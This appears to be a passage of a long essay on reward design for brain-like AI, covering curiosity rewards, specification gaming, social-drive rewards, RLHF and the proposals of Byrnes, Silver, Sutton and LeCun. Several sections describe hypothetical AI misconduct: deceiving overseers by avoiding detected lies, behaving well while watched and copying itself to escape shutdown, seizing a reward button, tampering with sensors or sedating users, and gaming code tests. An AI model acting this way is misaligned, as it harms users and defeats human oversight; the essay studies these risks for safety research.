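Here h is everything that happens during the life of an agent that learns from r, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. The average is taken over all the environments the agent might face. The designer can always use fitness itself as the reward, so the best reward function does at least as well as fitness would, and sometimes much better.

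In one experiment, a simulated bird lived for 10,000 steps in a small world with three dead-end corridors. A worm was at the end of one corridor, and the bird could see it only from the same square. When the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness was the number of worms eaten.

The bird learned a world model and planned with it, but the model assumed that the current observation contained everything relevant. It therefore could not represent the fact that the bird had just checked a corridor and found it empty. The researchers searched for the best reward of this form:

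r = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

Here, c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second part is therefore a curiosity reward, which is larger for actions the bird has not taken recently in that situation.

| Reward | Weight on eating (a) | Weight on curiosity (b) | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
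| No reward, so random movement | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

When the bird was rewarded only for eating, it usually got stuck, because its model predicted food in places where it had eaten before. It did much worse than a bird that moved at random. Under the best reward, the bird earns about 0.98 for taking an action it last took 100 steps ago, while eating a worm adds only 0.15. A designer who cared only about how many worms the bird ate should therefore have rewarded it mainly for exploring.

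The bird needed this curiosity reward throughout its life because the worm kept moving, whereas Agent57's bandit could choose less curious policies once they scored better. Developers who wanted only capability would therefore have a reason to make the bird's curiosity permanent. But the reward made up for a flaw in the bird's world model, and a bird that remembered which corridors it had checked might not have needed it. Singh and colleagues see compensating for an agent's limitations as a major function of intrinsic rewards.

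The same framework could in principle produce a social drive if agents with one had higher fitness, but this experiment could not have done so because the bird lived alone.

### Tuning the reward to raise the score

If the best reward depends on the agent's limitations, a reward that suits one learning algorithm may not suit another. Booth and colleagues tested this in Hungry Thirsty, a grid world adapted from earlier work by Singh and colleagues. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after drinking it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

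A reward function in this world is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by the agents' true scores. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the functions again. The correlation between rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones.

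One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 in every other state. Agents trained on it were not hungry on about 24% of training steps when the discount factor was 0.8, and on about 3% when it was 0.99.

Switching algorithms had a similar effect. In a test of 107 reward functions that people had written, the rankings for most pairs of algorithms were unrelated or only weakly related.

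The researchers also watched 30 people design a reward for this world and choose the algorithm and its settings. Most were graduate students, and all had used, researched or studied reinforcement learning. Each had about an hour, and those whose agents scored among the top ten earned a bonus. Every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone, but 97% of the participants added shaping.

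Only 47% of participants submitted a reward whose best policy was correct wherever the food and water were. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever, even though the numbers seem to rank the four states sensibly. An agent that stays at the water and drinks can collect 0.3 on most steps, whereas a trip to the food risks a run of −1s on the way back.

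Most participants rated each state separately, without working out how the rewards would add up over time. Many also tuned their reward function too closely to one algorithm. Of the 22 participants whose reward functions could be checked for this, 15 had discarded one that, with at least one standard algorithm, worked much better than the one they submitted.

All these results come from one small grid world. If they hold more widely, the exact rewards used for Agent57 or DreamerV3 would be a poor guide to what suits a brain-like learner. That learner's developers would probably have to retune the rewards, and they would keep whatever changes raised the scores they were measuring.

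### Fixing the failures that developers notice

A reward function can sometimes give a high score to behavior its developers did not want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used these points as the reward, assuming they would reflect success in the race.

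The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% more than human players on average. DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour, known as specification gaming, to a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm.

A reward that developers write themselves can have the same problem. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox describes an agent that gets 1 for every move towards a goal and 0 for every other move. If it starts five squares away, going straight to the goal earns 5, while stepping back and forth for 100 moves earns 50. A reward of −1 for every move until the agent arrives avoids this, because the total is then highest when the agent takes the fewest moves.

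Developers often correct such problems once they see them. Mathewson describes an agent that Sony AI trained to play the racing game Gran Turismo. With a reward for progress around the track, the agent could learn to follow a fast opponent instead of risking a collision, so the developers added a reward for overtaking. Developers might similarly add a social reward if they noticed a failure caused by an agent's lack of concern for people.

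However, a reward function can have serious flaws that do not show up in the trained agent. Knox and colleagues compared the total reward for a car that stays parked with the total for one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. In seven of the nine driving papers that gave enough information to calculate both totals, the crash earned more. This can easily happen when a car is rewarded for progress. In an example from Knox's lecture, a car that drives four stretches of road and then crashes gets 1 for each stretch and −1 for the crash, for a total of 3, while a parked car gets 0.

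The other two reward functions still tolerated a very high risk. To see how this can happen, suppose that a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. If one trip in ten ends in a crash, the average reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so driving is better than staying parked. Driving remains better until one trip in six ends in a crash. None of the nine reward functions required a car to be safer than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the US. Even the strictest would have favoured driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a driver. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

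A driving agent that loses too much reward for crashing early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the agent improves.

No blatantly catastrophic loopholes were found in the trained cars' behaviour, perhaps because the developers had adjusted the rewards whenever they saw one. But a reward that has been adjusted until the agent drives acceptably is not necessarily a good description of safe driving. A more capable learner might find high-reward behaviour that the original agent missed.

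Specification gaming has also continued in newer agents. For example, agents built on language models have gamed the tests that developers use to check the code these agents write. Language models learn from large amounts of human text as well as from reward, so they are only indirect evidence about a brain-like learner.

Developers can patch a reward function each time they notice a failure, but Byrnes expects this to stop working eventually for brain-like AGI.

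## Has anyone built social drives into capable agents?

Researchers have built rewards that resemble social drives, but mostly for small agents in studies of cooperation. Of two well-known examples from 2018, one penalises an agent when its payoff differs from other agents' payoffs, and the other rewards an agent for changing what other agents do. The developers of Agent57, MuZero, the Dreamer series, XLand, AdA, SIMA 2 and the best-known Minecraft agents used neither reward. Language models are a bigger exception to Byrnes's prediction, because developers routinely train them on a reward for answers that people prefer.

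### Two games about sharing apples

Both research teams used the same two games, in which five agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple gives a reward of 1 to the agent that collects it.

- In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river, and no apples grow if there is too much of it. An agent can't pick apples while it is cleaning. Each agent does best by staying in the orchard while others clean, but if they all stay there, nobody gets any apples.
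- In Harvest, picked apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. The chance of regrowth at each step is 5% with three or more apples within two squares, 0.5% with one, and zero with none. An agent gains by picking quickly, but a group that does so destroys the orchard.

The agents can also fine each other. A fine takes 50 points from the target and 1 point from the agent that imposes it. Both games are social dilemmas, where selfish behaviour benefits the individual in the short term but leaves everyone worse off if every agent does it.

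### Inequity aversion

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a formula that economists use to explain why people share money in laboratory games. Agent i's reward at each step is

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

rᵢ is the agent's own task reward, N is the number of agents, and each sum runs over all the other agents j. The first penalty applies when others are ahead, and the second when the agent is ahead. The researchers describe the penalties as simple models of envy and guilt.

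The quantity e is a running total of recent rewards. The agents rarely eat apples on the same step, so comparing their rewards step by step would make little sense. Instead, the algorithm updates each total like this:

e = γλ × (previous e) + r

If γλ is 0.9, an apple from ten steps ago still counts for 0.35.

The best results came with the envy weight α at 5 and the guilt weight β at 0.05. Suppose one agent has a running total of 6 and the other four have 2 each. If the leader has the guilt penalty, it loses 0.05/4 × (4 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 0.2 per step. If one of the others has the envy penalty, it loses 5/4 × 4 = 5 per step.

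Agents with only the task reward failed to cooperate in either game. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents did much better because two of them consistently cleaned the river. Envy did not help there. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but one envious agent among five was enough to save the orchard, because it fined the agents that picked too much. The fines wasted a large share of the group's reward.

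Both penalties helped the agents learn because they came early. An agent that neglects the river gets ahead immediately, while the shortage of apples comes much later. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared.

They also put two agents in separate rooms and let one of them press a button that gave all its remaining apples to the other. Ordinary agents never pressed it, while guilty agents pressed it significantly more often, even though they could only lose apples by doing so. In another version, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer agent's apples, though they gained none themselves.

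### Social influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined the task reward with a reward, c, for influence over other agents. For one other agent, it is

c = Σ p(a | what I did) × ln[p(a | what I did) / p(a)]

The sum runs over the actions a that the other agent could take. The first probability is the chance that the other agent takes action a, given what the influencer did. The second, p(a), is the average of that chance over everything the influencer might have done instead. With several other agents, the algorithm adds up the results.

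Suppose another agent would normally walk north with probability 0.5, but the influencer's move raises this to 0.9. The reward is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the move doesn't change the other agent's probabilities, the reward is zero. On average, the reward measures how much information the influencer's actions carry about the other agent's actions, so the researchers call it a social form of empowerment.

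The influence reward had three versions. In the first, the training software calculated the probabilities of the other agents' actions directly from their policies. In the second, the agents could send each other messages, and the influence reward trained only the choice of message. In the third, each agent learned its own model of how the others behave and used it to estimate its influence.

| Reward | Cleanup, group score | Harvest, group score |
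|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, using others' policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, using a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat the task reward alone. Jaques and colleagues emphasise that influence could also beat inequity aversion, but no single version did so in both games.

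In one Cleanup run, the influencer stood still unless an apple was available. Other agents could then tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their view, which helped them and gave it influence over them. The messages also seem to have been useful, since agents that were influenced more often tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

### Is this caring about others?

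The influence reward can produce behaviour that looks kind. In a separate test, an agent could either let another agent out of a box or keep eating from an unlimited supply of apples. An ordinary agent never opened the box, but one with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes, because a free agent has more ways to respond.

But the formula has no term for whether the other agent benefits. Blocking its path or threatening it with fines could also change its behaviour and so count as influence. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence may not always be cooperative. They argue that messages are safer, because a listener can ignore useless ones, but they note that lying might benefit an agent that meets others only once.

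Guilt is closer to caring because it depends on how the others are doing, but it concerns only the gap between agents. If all five have nothing, nobody feels guilty, and an agent with less than everyone else has no stake in their welfare.

The most direct approach is to reward an agent for other agents' rewards. Jaques and colleagues tried this as a comparison:

r = own reward + η × (sum of the others' rewards)

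With η at 0.85, agents driven to raise the group's total scored higher as a group in both games than agents with only the task reward. In Cleanup, though, every solution with a group score above 20 left at least one agent with no positive reward of its own.

Among agents known mainly for their capability, OpenAI Five came closest to having a social drive with its "team spirit" setting, but its heroes were also rewarded when the other team did badly. XLand's goals could refer to other players, but the reward depended only on whether the goal was met.

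DeepMind researchers worked on both 2018 studies, so the company that built Agent57, MuZero and XLand had such rewards available, though they would be no use to an Atari agent playing alone. Inequity aversion also requires the agent to see everyone's reward. Designers can easily arrange that in a game about apples, but an agent can't directly observe how well people's lives are going.

Later work has tried to fill this gap. In 2024, Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues introduced EMOTE, which estimates another agent's reward by assuming that its goals are analogous to the learner's own. For example, one agent's attraction to green balls might correspond to another's attraction to red ones. This helps an agent understand what others want, but a developer would still have to make it care. *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (Hewson, 2024) proposes doing so with an intrinsic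 reward for kindness, defined as altruism that aims to maximise others' reward. The results from Cleanup suggest that such a reward would also need a rule for dividing benefits among the recipients.

### Rewards for behaviour and rewards for thoughts

A reward function that counts apples or fines depends only on what happens in the world. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025) calls such rewards "behaviorist", after the school of psychology that studied outward behaviour and ignored thoughts and feelings. Game scores and Minecraft milestones are behaviorist rewards, but curiosity is not, because it depends on what the agent's own networks have learned, so a room that looks exactly the same on two visits can give different rewards.

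Byrnes also puts human social drives in the second group. In *Reward Function Design*, he imagines being offered a cup of bubble tea for his spouse in exchange for secretly destroying a distant planet of happy aliens. He says he would refuse because the thought of the aliens suffering triggers a negative reward in his brain, even though he would never see them.

An AI with a behaviorist reward would have no such reaction. Suppose its developers penalise lying whenever they detect it. They will miss some lies, and those lies may earn reward. Over time, the rule "don't get caught lying" fits the rewards more consistently than "don't lie", so Byrnes expects a capable learner to adopt it. He compares this with MuZero learning that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous except when they turn blue.

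Byrnes argues that testing the AI with fake opportunities to misbehave, and punishing it if it takes them, wouldn't solve the problem. He compares the AI to a prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes but would still leave if a riot opened the gates. The punishments taught the prisoner which attempts fail, but didn't stop him from wanting to be free.

Byrnes says this argument is not conclusive, because reinforcement learning often fails to find the strategy with the highest reward. A reward that depends on thoughts isn't automatically safer, either. He believes curiosity makes an AI harder to align with human interests, and he has not yet explained to his own satisfaction how human social drives avoid the problem.

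### How the brain might do it

To copy a social drive, developers would first need to know how it works. Byrnes offers a hypothesis in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). Social drives are hard to explain because the Steering Subsystem, which supplies the rewards, does not understand the world. A thought such as "Zoe is upset" exists only as a learned pattern of activity in the cortex, and evolution could not have determined in advance which pattern it would be.

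His solution has four parts:

1. **Detectors for people.** Simple circuits in the brainstem react to faces, voices and other signs of a person. They switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of a person".
2. **Predictors.** Other circuits learn which thoughts usually come with this signal. They can then switch it on when the person is not there, so thinking about an absent friend is enough.
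3. **Control of attention and learning.** The brainstem directs attention to whatever triggered a detector, and the predictors learn only at suitable moments. Otherwise, someone who noticed a spider while daydreaming about a singer might learn to fear the singer.
4. **A brief reading of the other person's feelings.** When the "person" signal comes on, the brain stops attending to its own body for a fraction of a second. Any feeling that is active in the cortex at that moment probably belongs to the brain's idea of the other person. The Steering Subsystem can recognise it, because the predictors have already learned what the same feeling is like in one's own body.

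The Steering Subsystem can then turn this feeling into a reward, roughly as follows:

social reward = friendliness × importance × how pleased the other person seems

Friendliness is positive for friends and negative for enemies, so a friend's pain feels bad and an enemy's pain feels good. Importance reflects how much seems to be at stake with a person, so a boss's displeasure hurts more than a neighbour's, even if both count as friends.

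The same circuit could also explain why people want to be liked. It reacts strongly to eye contact and to being spoken to, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about us. We therefore learn to want others to feel pleased *with us*. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the resulting rewards into four kinds:

| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
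|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: I want them to be happy | Approval: I want them to think well of me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: I want them to suffer | Provocation: I want to pick a fight |

Copying this circuit faithfully would therefore bring spite as well as compassion. Even sympathy has drawbacks. Someone who feels bad about a friend's suffering can feel better by helping, but also by looking away, deciding that the friend is really fine, or no longer seeing them as a person. Byrnes thinks the wish for approval partly prevents this, because people like to see themselves as compassionate.

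Much of the hypothesis remains uncertain, and its May 2026 preprint still has "a sketch" in the title. Byrnes is confident about the first two parts, fairly confident about the other two, and considers the compassion circuit speculative and "oversimplified at best". He can only guess where in the hypothalamus the "person" signal is, and he leaves mostly open how the brain decides who is a friend. Play, loneliness and the wish to be feared probably involve other circuits. He suggests starting with the brain's face detector and tracing where its outputs go.

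### Language models and human approval

Developers of language models do not need to solve this problem to reward a model for pleasing people. They ask people to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, then train a reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, R, and the same formula as in Motif converts two scores into the probability of each choice. For each comparison, training reduces

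loss = −ln p(the answer that the person preferred)

The loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 point more than the other, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point less.

The language model then writes new answers, and the reward model scores them. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model, much as VPT's developers did:

r = R(answer) − β × ln[π(answer) / π_original(answer)]

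If an answer has become ten times as likely as it originally was and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23.

This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is the best counterexample to the claim that developers leave social rewards out. Language models are the most capable general AI systems so far, and RLHF rewards them for something like approval. The reward can also reflect moral judgements. If people consistently prefer honest answers and reject cruel ones, the reward model learns to give honest answers high scores and cruel ones low scores.

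Still, RLHF only partly resembles the brain's approval reward. A person can feel proud or ashamed when nobody is watching, just by imagining what a friend would think. The reward model scores only the text it receives, so Byrnes classes RLHF as behaviorist. An answer that falsely claims to have checked the facts can score as well as an honest one if the reward model can't detect the false claim. Also, the people who judge an answer may not be the people it affects.

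Byrnes argues that RLHF has been fairly harmless because it changes the model only slightly. He says that most of a language model's ability comes from pretraining on text, and that RLHF makes the model more polite and relevant but a little less competent. A brain-like learner would get its abilities from reinforcement learning, so it would have far more opportunity to find and exploit errors in the reward model.

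Developers have thus added a reward for approval that did not make their models more capable, presumably because people prefer to use the resulting models. This counts against versions of the prediction that assume developers care only about capability. It doesn't show that they would install sympathy or guilt, which would have to influence an agent even when no judge could see what it was doing.

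### Could empathy develop by itself?

Millidge (2023) argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that empathy can arise without a special reward in any agent that learns both a world model and a reward predictor. If so, it would matter less whether developers installed social drives.

Such an agent can't experience every situation, so its reward predictor has to generalise from those it has. An efficient world model will probably also represent "I am in pain" and "someone else is in pain" in similar ways, because keeping separate versions of every concept would take more memory and data. A predictor that has learned that the agent's own pain is bad may then predict that another's pain is bad too. The agent would start to avoid causing it, even though its reward function is purely selfish.

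Millidge's theory implies that empathy should be stronger towards creatures more like oneself. This fits evidence that people empathise more with members of their own group and with species more closely related to humans. Millidge also cites experiments in which rats refused to pull a lever for food if doing so gave another rat a painful shock.

Byrnes disagrees in *Against empathy-by-default*, arguing that the two situations are not very similar, and that brains easily learn different feelings about things that have something in common, such as tofu and feta cheese. The agent also keeps learning, which is a further problem. Suppose its predictor gives a value of −10 to its own pain and, by mistake, to another agent's pain. The agent receives no negative reward when it sees the other agent hurt. If each error moves that prediction a tenth of the way towards zero, it will be about −1.2 after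 20 events.

Byrnes's own hypothesis avoids this because the generalisation happens before the reward. In his account, the brain produces a real negative reward when a person thinks about a friend's pain, so the value system has no error to correct. The predictors behind that reward also stop updating when no other person is present, so they don't learn to stop responding while the friend is absent.

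His objection is weaker for an agent whose reward predictor stops learning. Dreamer 4's developers froze its reward predictor before the agent practised in imagination, so any accidental generalisation would have survived that stage. But a brain-like AGI would probably need to keep learning throughout its life.

A comment in the online discussion, *I expected quite different argument for empathy*, takes the middle position that learned reward models make empathy possible, but that the agent will lose it once it has enough information to distinguish the two cases. Something else, such as an innate drive, would have to preserve it.

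Millidge also accepts that this basic empathy would not be enough. People can suppress it towards rivals and outsiders, as the history of war shows. An AI running in a data centre might also represent its own states very differently from human ones, although training on human text could bring them closer. Millidge suggests that developers could check for empathy during training by presenting an agent with test situations and measuring how its reward predictor responds to other people's experiences.

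## What rewards do the builders of brain-like learners propose?

Several prominent researchers want to build agents that learn mainly from their own experience, much as Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to do. David Silver and Richard Sutton propose rewards based on real-world measurements, with user feedback determining which measurements count. Yann LeCun proposes hardwired drives that include empathy as well as curiosity, which makes his proposal the clearest exception to Byrnes's prediction. Byrnes has made much the same objection to both proposals, that nobody knows how to write a reward function that would make such an agent care about people.

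### One reward and many abilities

*Reward is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, suggests that an agent could develop all the abilities we associate with intelligence by maximising a single reward in a sufficiently rich environment. Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning.

One of their examples is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To earn much reward, the robot has to recognise dirty dishes, handle them, remember where they go, and encourage young children to make less mess. Its developers would not need to reward each ability separately.

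Under this reward, the children matter to the robot only because they affect the kitchen. The robot would learn what pleases or upsets them if that helped it keep the floor clean, and it would have a reason to frighten them if that worked better than asking politely. The hypothesis therefore fits Byrnes's view that an agent can be socially skilled without a social drive.

It is less useful to a developer who has to choose a reward, because it concerns what a good enough learner could do, not how long the learning would take. MuZero scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge when it learned only from the game's points.

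### Heart rate, sleep and exam results

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) describe agents that would learn over months or years from the results of their actions. They expect these agents to surpass people in many fields, and they think human judgement is the wrong source of reward for reaching that level. An expert who rates a cake recipe before anyone bakes it can reward only ideas the expert already appreciates, while someone who has eaten the cake can report whether it was good.

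They call the second kind of reward "grounded" because it measures a consequence. Their examples include profit, exam results, energy consumption, carbon dioxide levels, hunger and pain.

An agent that pursued one such signal forever would be hard to direct, so Silver and Sutton suggest making the reward function a neural network. It would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and return a number. The network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps if the user asked to get fitter, or use exam results if they asked for help with Spanish. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and training on those reports would adjust the network to choose better combinations.

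Silver and Sutton do not give a formula, but a simple version would be a weighted sum:

r = w₁ × steps/10,000 + w₂ × hours of sleep/8

Suppose the weights start at 1 for steps and 0.5 for sleep. A user who walks 6,000 steps a day and sleeps for eight hours gives the agent a reward of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. The agent then persuades the user to go for long walks at dawn, which doubles the steps but cuts sleep to six hours, and the reward rises to about 1.58. The exhausted user complains, and the network changes the weights to 0.5 and 2. The old routine now gives 2.3 and the dawn walks give 2.1, so the agent has a reason to let the user sleep.

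This design has two levels. The agent acts to increase the measurements, while the network chooses what to measure in order to increase the user's satisfaction. The experiment by Singh, Lewis and colleagues was similar, in that the designers wanted the bird to eat worms but rewarded it mainly for exploring.

Silver and Sutton argue that this could make agents safer. If an agent told to make paperclips began to alarm people, the network could change the reward before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They add that real-world experiments take time, which may slow AI that improves itself. But they acknowledge that such agents would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

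The plan only partly fits Byrnes's prediction. Its main rewards are for tasks, and it mentions curiosity as an established exploration technique. But the user's satisfaction works somewhat like approval, as it does for language models.

### Byrnes on the fitness example

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful AI will probably come from agents of this kind but disagrees that the proposed reward would control them. A capable agent could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to increase recorded sleep, or force the user to exercise under threat of death.

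The first two of these tricks are easy to add to the weighted sum:

| What the agent arranges | Steps recorded | Hours of sleep recorded | Reward, first weights | Reward, revised weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's old routine | 6,000 | 8 | 1.10 | 2.30 |
| Long walks at dawn | 12,000 | 6 | 1.58 | 2.10 |
| A paint shaker and a sedative | 50,000 | 12 | 5.75 | 5.50 |

The new weights fixed the problem with the walks, but cheating earns the most reward under both sets of weights. Byrnes imagines a network that chooses among combinations of 100 signals, and calls the result a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every available reward function favours some dangerous plan, choosing cleverly among them doesn't help.

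The user's feedback has the same weakness, since the agent could threaten or manipulate the user into giving good ratings. In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggested a system could respond to people's signals of distress and happiness. Silver also said he did not claim to have the answers and that the problem needed an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that an agent could get signals of happiness by changing the people who give them.

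Shorter-term goals would reduce the danger. An agent rewarded for the user's fitness over the next hour has little reason to build up money or power. But it also has little reason to make long-term plans, which are one of the main attractions of the agents Silver and Sutton describe.

### Learning about people without caring about them

Silver and Sutton hope that an agent could notice when it causes distress and change its behaviour. Byrnes distinguishes noticing distress from minding it. If you see Ahmed wait in a queue and then get an ice cream, you learn what he wants and how to get an ice cream. But you'll join the queue only if you already like ice cream or have some other drive, such as a wish to fit in or to be like Ahmed.

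Most people do have such drives, so they find it natural to pick up norms by watching others. An agent without them would treat the same observations only as information. It could know that a user was miserable and still have no reason to help, unless the misery affected its reward.

Byrnes thinks people draw the wrong lesson about this from today's language models. Pretraining teaches a model to produce the text a person would have written, so the model learns to imitate human behaviour directly from observing it. A reinforcement learning agent that watches people learns to predict them, but it chooses its actions based on its own rewards. He therefore regards a language model's apparent kindness as modest evidence about that model and almost no evidence about an agent trained from scratch.

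### The patching loop

Reinforcement learning has produced impressive agents even though its rewards are so easy to exploit. Byrnes credits what he calls "the usual agent debugging loop":

1. Train the agent and see what it does.
2. If it does something unwanted, switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again.

Developers could use this loop on the boat in CoastRunners, for instance by adding rewards for waypoints along the course. Byrnes expects the loop to keep working and producing better and more profitable agents for some time.

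But this works only if the agent lets the developers finish the second step. An agent that plans well prepares for obstacles, just as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch from home. If the agent wants something its developers would object to, their attempt to switch it off is also an obstacle. It might behave well while they are watching and copy itself to other computers before they notice.

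Warnings might come first, such as a clumsy attempt to hide bad behaviour. Byrnes fears that developers would patch this like any other fault, see the behaviour disappear, and conclude that they had solved the problem. The record of self-driving cars gives this fear some support. Knox and colleagues found reward functions that scored a crash higher than staying parked, although the trained cars showed no blatantly catastrophic loophole.

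### Might reward hacking stop progress first?

A commenter on Byrnes's essay argues that reward hacking would make agents useless before it made them dangerous. If a company set a million AI researchers to work on improving AI, and they learned to write convincing papers about methods that don't work, progress would stall until somebody found a lasting remedy, which might also help with alignment. The commenter adds that AlphaZero and similar programs succeeded in games where cheating was hardly possible, so their record may not carry over to messier work.

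Byrnes answers with a reward button. A person asks the AI to earn a billion dollars and presses the button only after the money has arrived and a waiting period has passed without any sign of wrongdoing. The AI gets no reward for a plan that merely sounds good. Rewards would be rare, but he expects any AGI to be able to learn from them. The button would therefore keep the AI useful until the AI could seize it.

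Byrnes grants that this would not work for every job. People can often tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one, but they can't reliably tell whether an argument about AI alignment is correct, so an AI rewarded for such arguments would learn to be persuasive.

Another reader thinks the outcome depends on when patching fails. If it fails early, developers will have to invest in better methods to make progress. If it fails very late, AI may already have helped solve the problem. The dangerous case is in between, when AI can speed up AI development but can't yet do trustworthy alignment research.

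These objections weaken the claim that developers could reach AGI by patching alone. They do less to weaken Byrnes's more basic point, because a more capable agent might still exploit a reward that is good enough to produce useful work. He also says we could be all but certain that an agent of this kind that seemed friendly was pretending. That is harder to establish, because he accepts elsewhere that reinforcement learning often misses the highest-reward strategy, and because what an agent comes to want also depends on how its learned values generalise.

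### LeCun's hardwired costs

LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, set out a different design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. His agent uses a world model to predict the results of possible actions, then picks the actions with the lowest expected cost. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so the agent prefers smaller numbers. For each predicted state, it adds two parts:

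cost = intrinsic cost + critic's estimate

The intrinsic cost is hardwired and never learns. It is a weighted sum of basic drives, and another module, the configurator, can change the weights to suit the task. The critic does learn. It looks at an earlier state in memory and tries to predict the intrinsic cost that followed, so training reduces

(intrinsic cost at the later time − critic's earlier estimate)²

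Suppose a robot has enough charge for now but is walking away from its only charger. Its intrinsic cost is still 0, but in the past this situation has led to a flat battery, which has an intrinsic cost of 10. The critic learns to give the situation a value close to 10, and the robot turns back even if it doesn't plan far enough ahead to foresee the flat battery.

LeCun's design is close to Byrnes's picture of the brain. The intrinsic cost corresponds to the Steering Subsystem, and the critic corresponds to the learned value function. LeCun wanted the intrinsic cost to be impossible to change so that the agent's behaviour could not drift.

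His examples of intrinsic costs include a robot's equivalents of pain and hunger, such as excessive force on a joint or a low battery. He also suggests curiosity, a drive to stand up and walk, and social drives, such as seeking human company, enjoying praise and finding people's pain unpleasant. So at least one leading researcher has proposed building in the drives that Byrnes expects developers to leave out.

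Byrnes replied in 2023 that LeCun had named these drives without explaining how to compute them. A cost term for low battery can be computed from a voltage reading, but no sensor measures another person's pain. Developers could train a network to recognise pained faces and voices, but the agent could then reduce its cost by keeping people out of sight or sedating them. Byrnes also pointed out that the critic can be wrong in unfamiliar situations, and that an agent searching for low-cost plans will tend to find plans whose cost the critic underestimates.

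LeCun continues to favour built-in drives. In 2025 he named submission to humans and empathy as the two most important, alongside many simpler rules, such as not running people over. He has compared making AI safe to the way engineers gradually made jet engines safe. This is the same patching loop, but an AI, unlike an engine, could plan around its engineers. Still, Byrnes and LeCun agree on what the reward function should contain, and differ mainly over how hard it is to write and how many attempts developers will get.

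### Three new companies

Silver, Sutton and LeCun have all since founded companies, which makes their plans more than academic.

Silver runs Ineffable Intelligence in London. In *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, Kahn (2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describe a "superlearner" that would begin without pretraining or human data and learn in "a world built to teach it". They say the ideas in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* guide the company.

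Neither article describes the superlearner's reward function. That choice is unusually important under this plan because an agent trained without human data cannot pick up kindness from human text. If its training world also contains no people, the user feedback Silver and Sutton propose would have to come later, when the agent might already be very capable.

Wojciech Czarnecki, who will oversee the company's science team, has worked on a two-level reward before. He helped build DeepMind's agents for a capture-the-flag video game. Each agent learned from its own set of rewards for events such as picking up a flag, and a selection process kept the sets that led to more wins. Winning was the higher-level goal, the role that Silver and Sutton propose for the user's satisfaction.

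Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed started Oak Lab in July 2026. Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" in the announcement, quoted in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, the lab's long-term aim is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. The article covers how the agent should learn but not what its reward should be.

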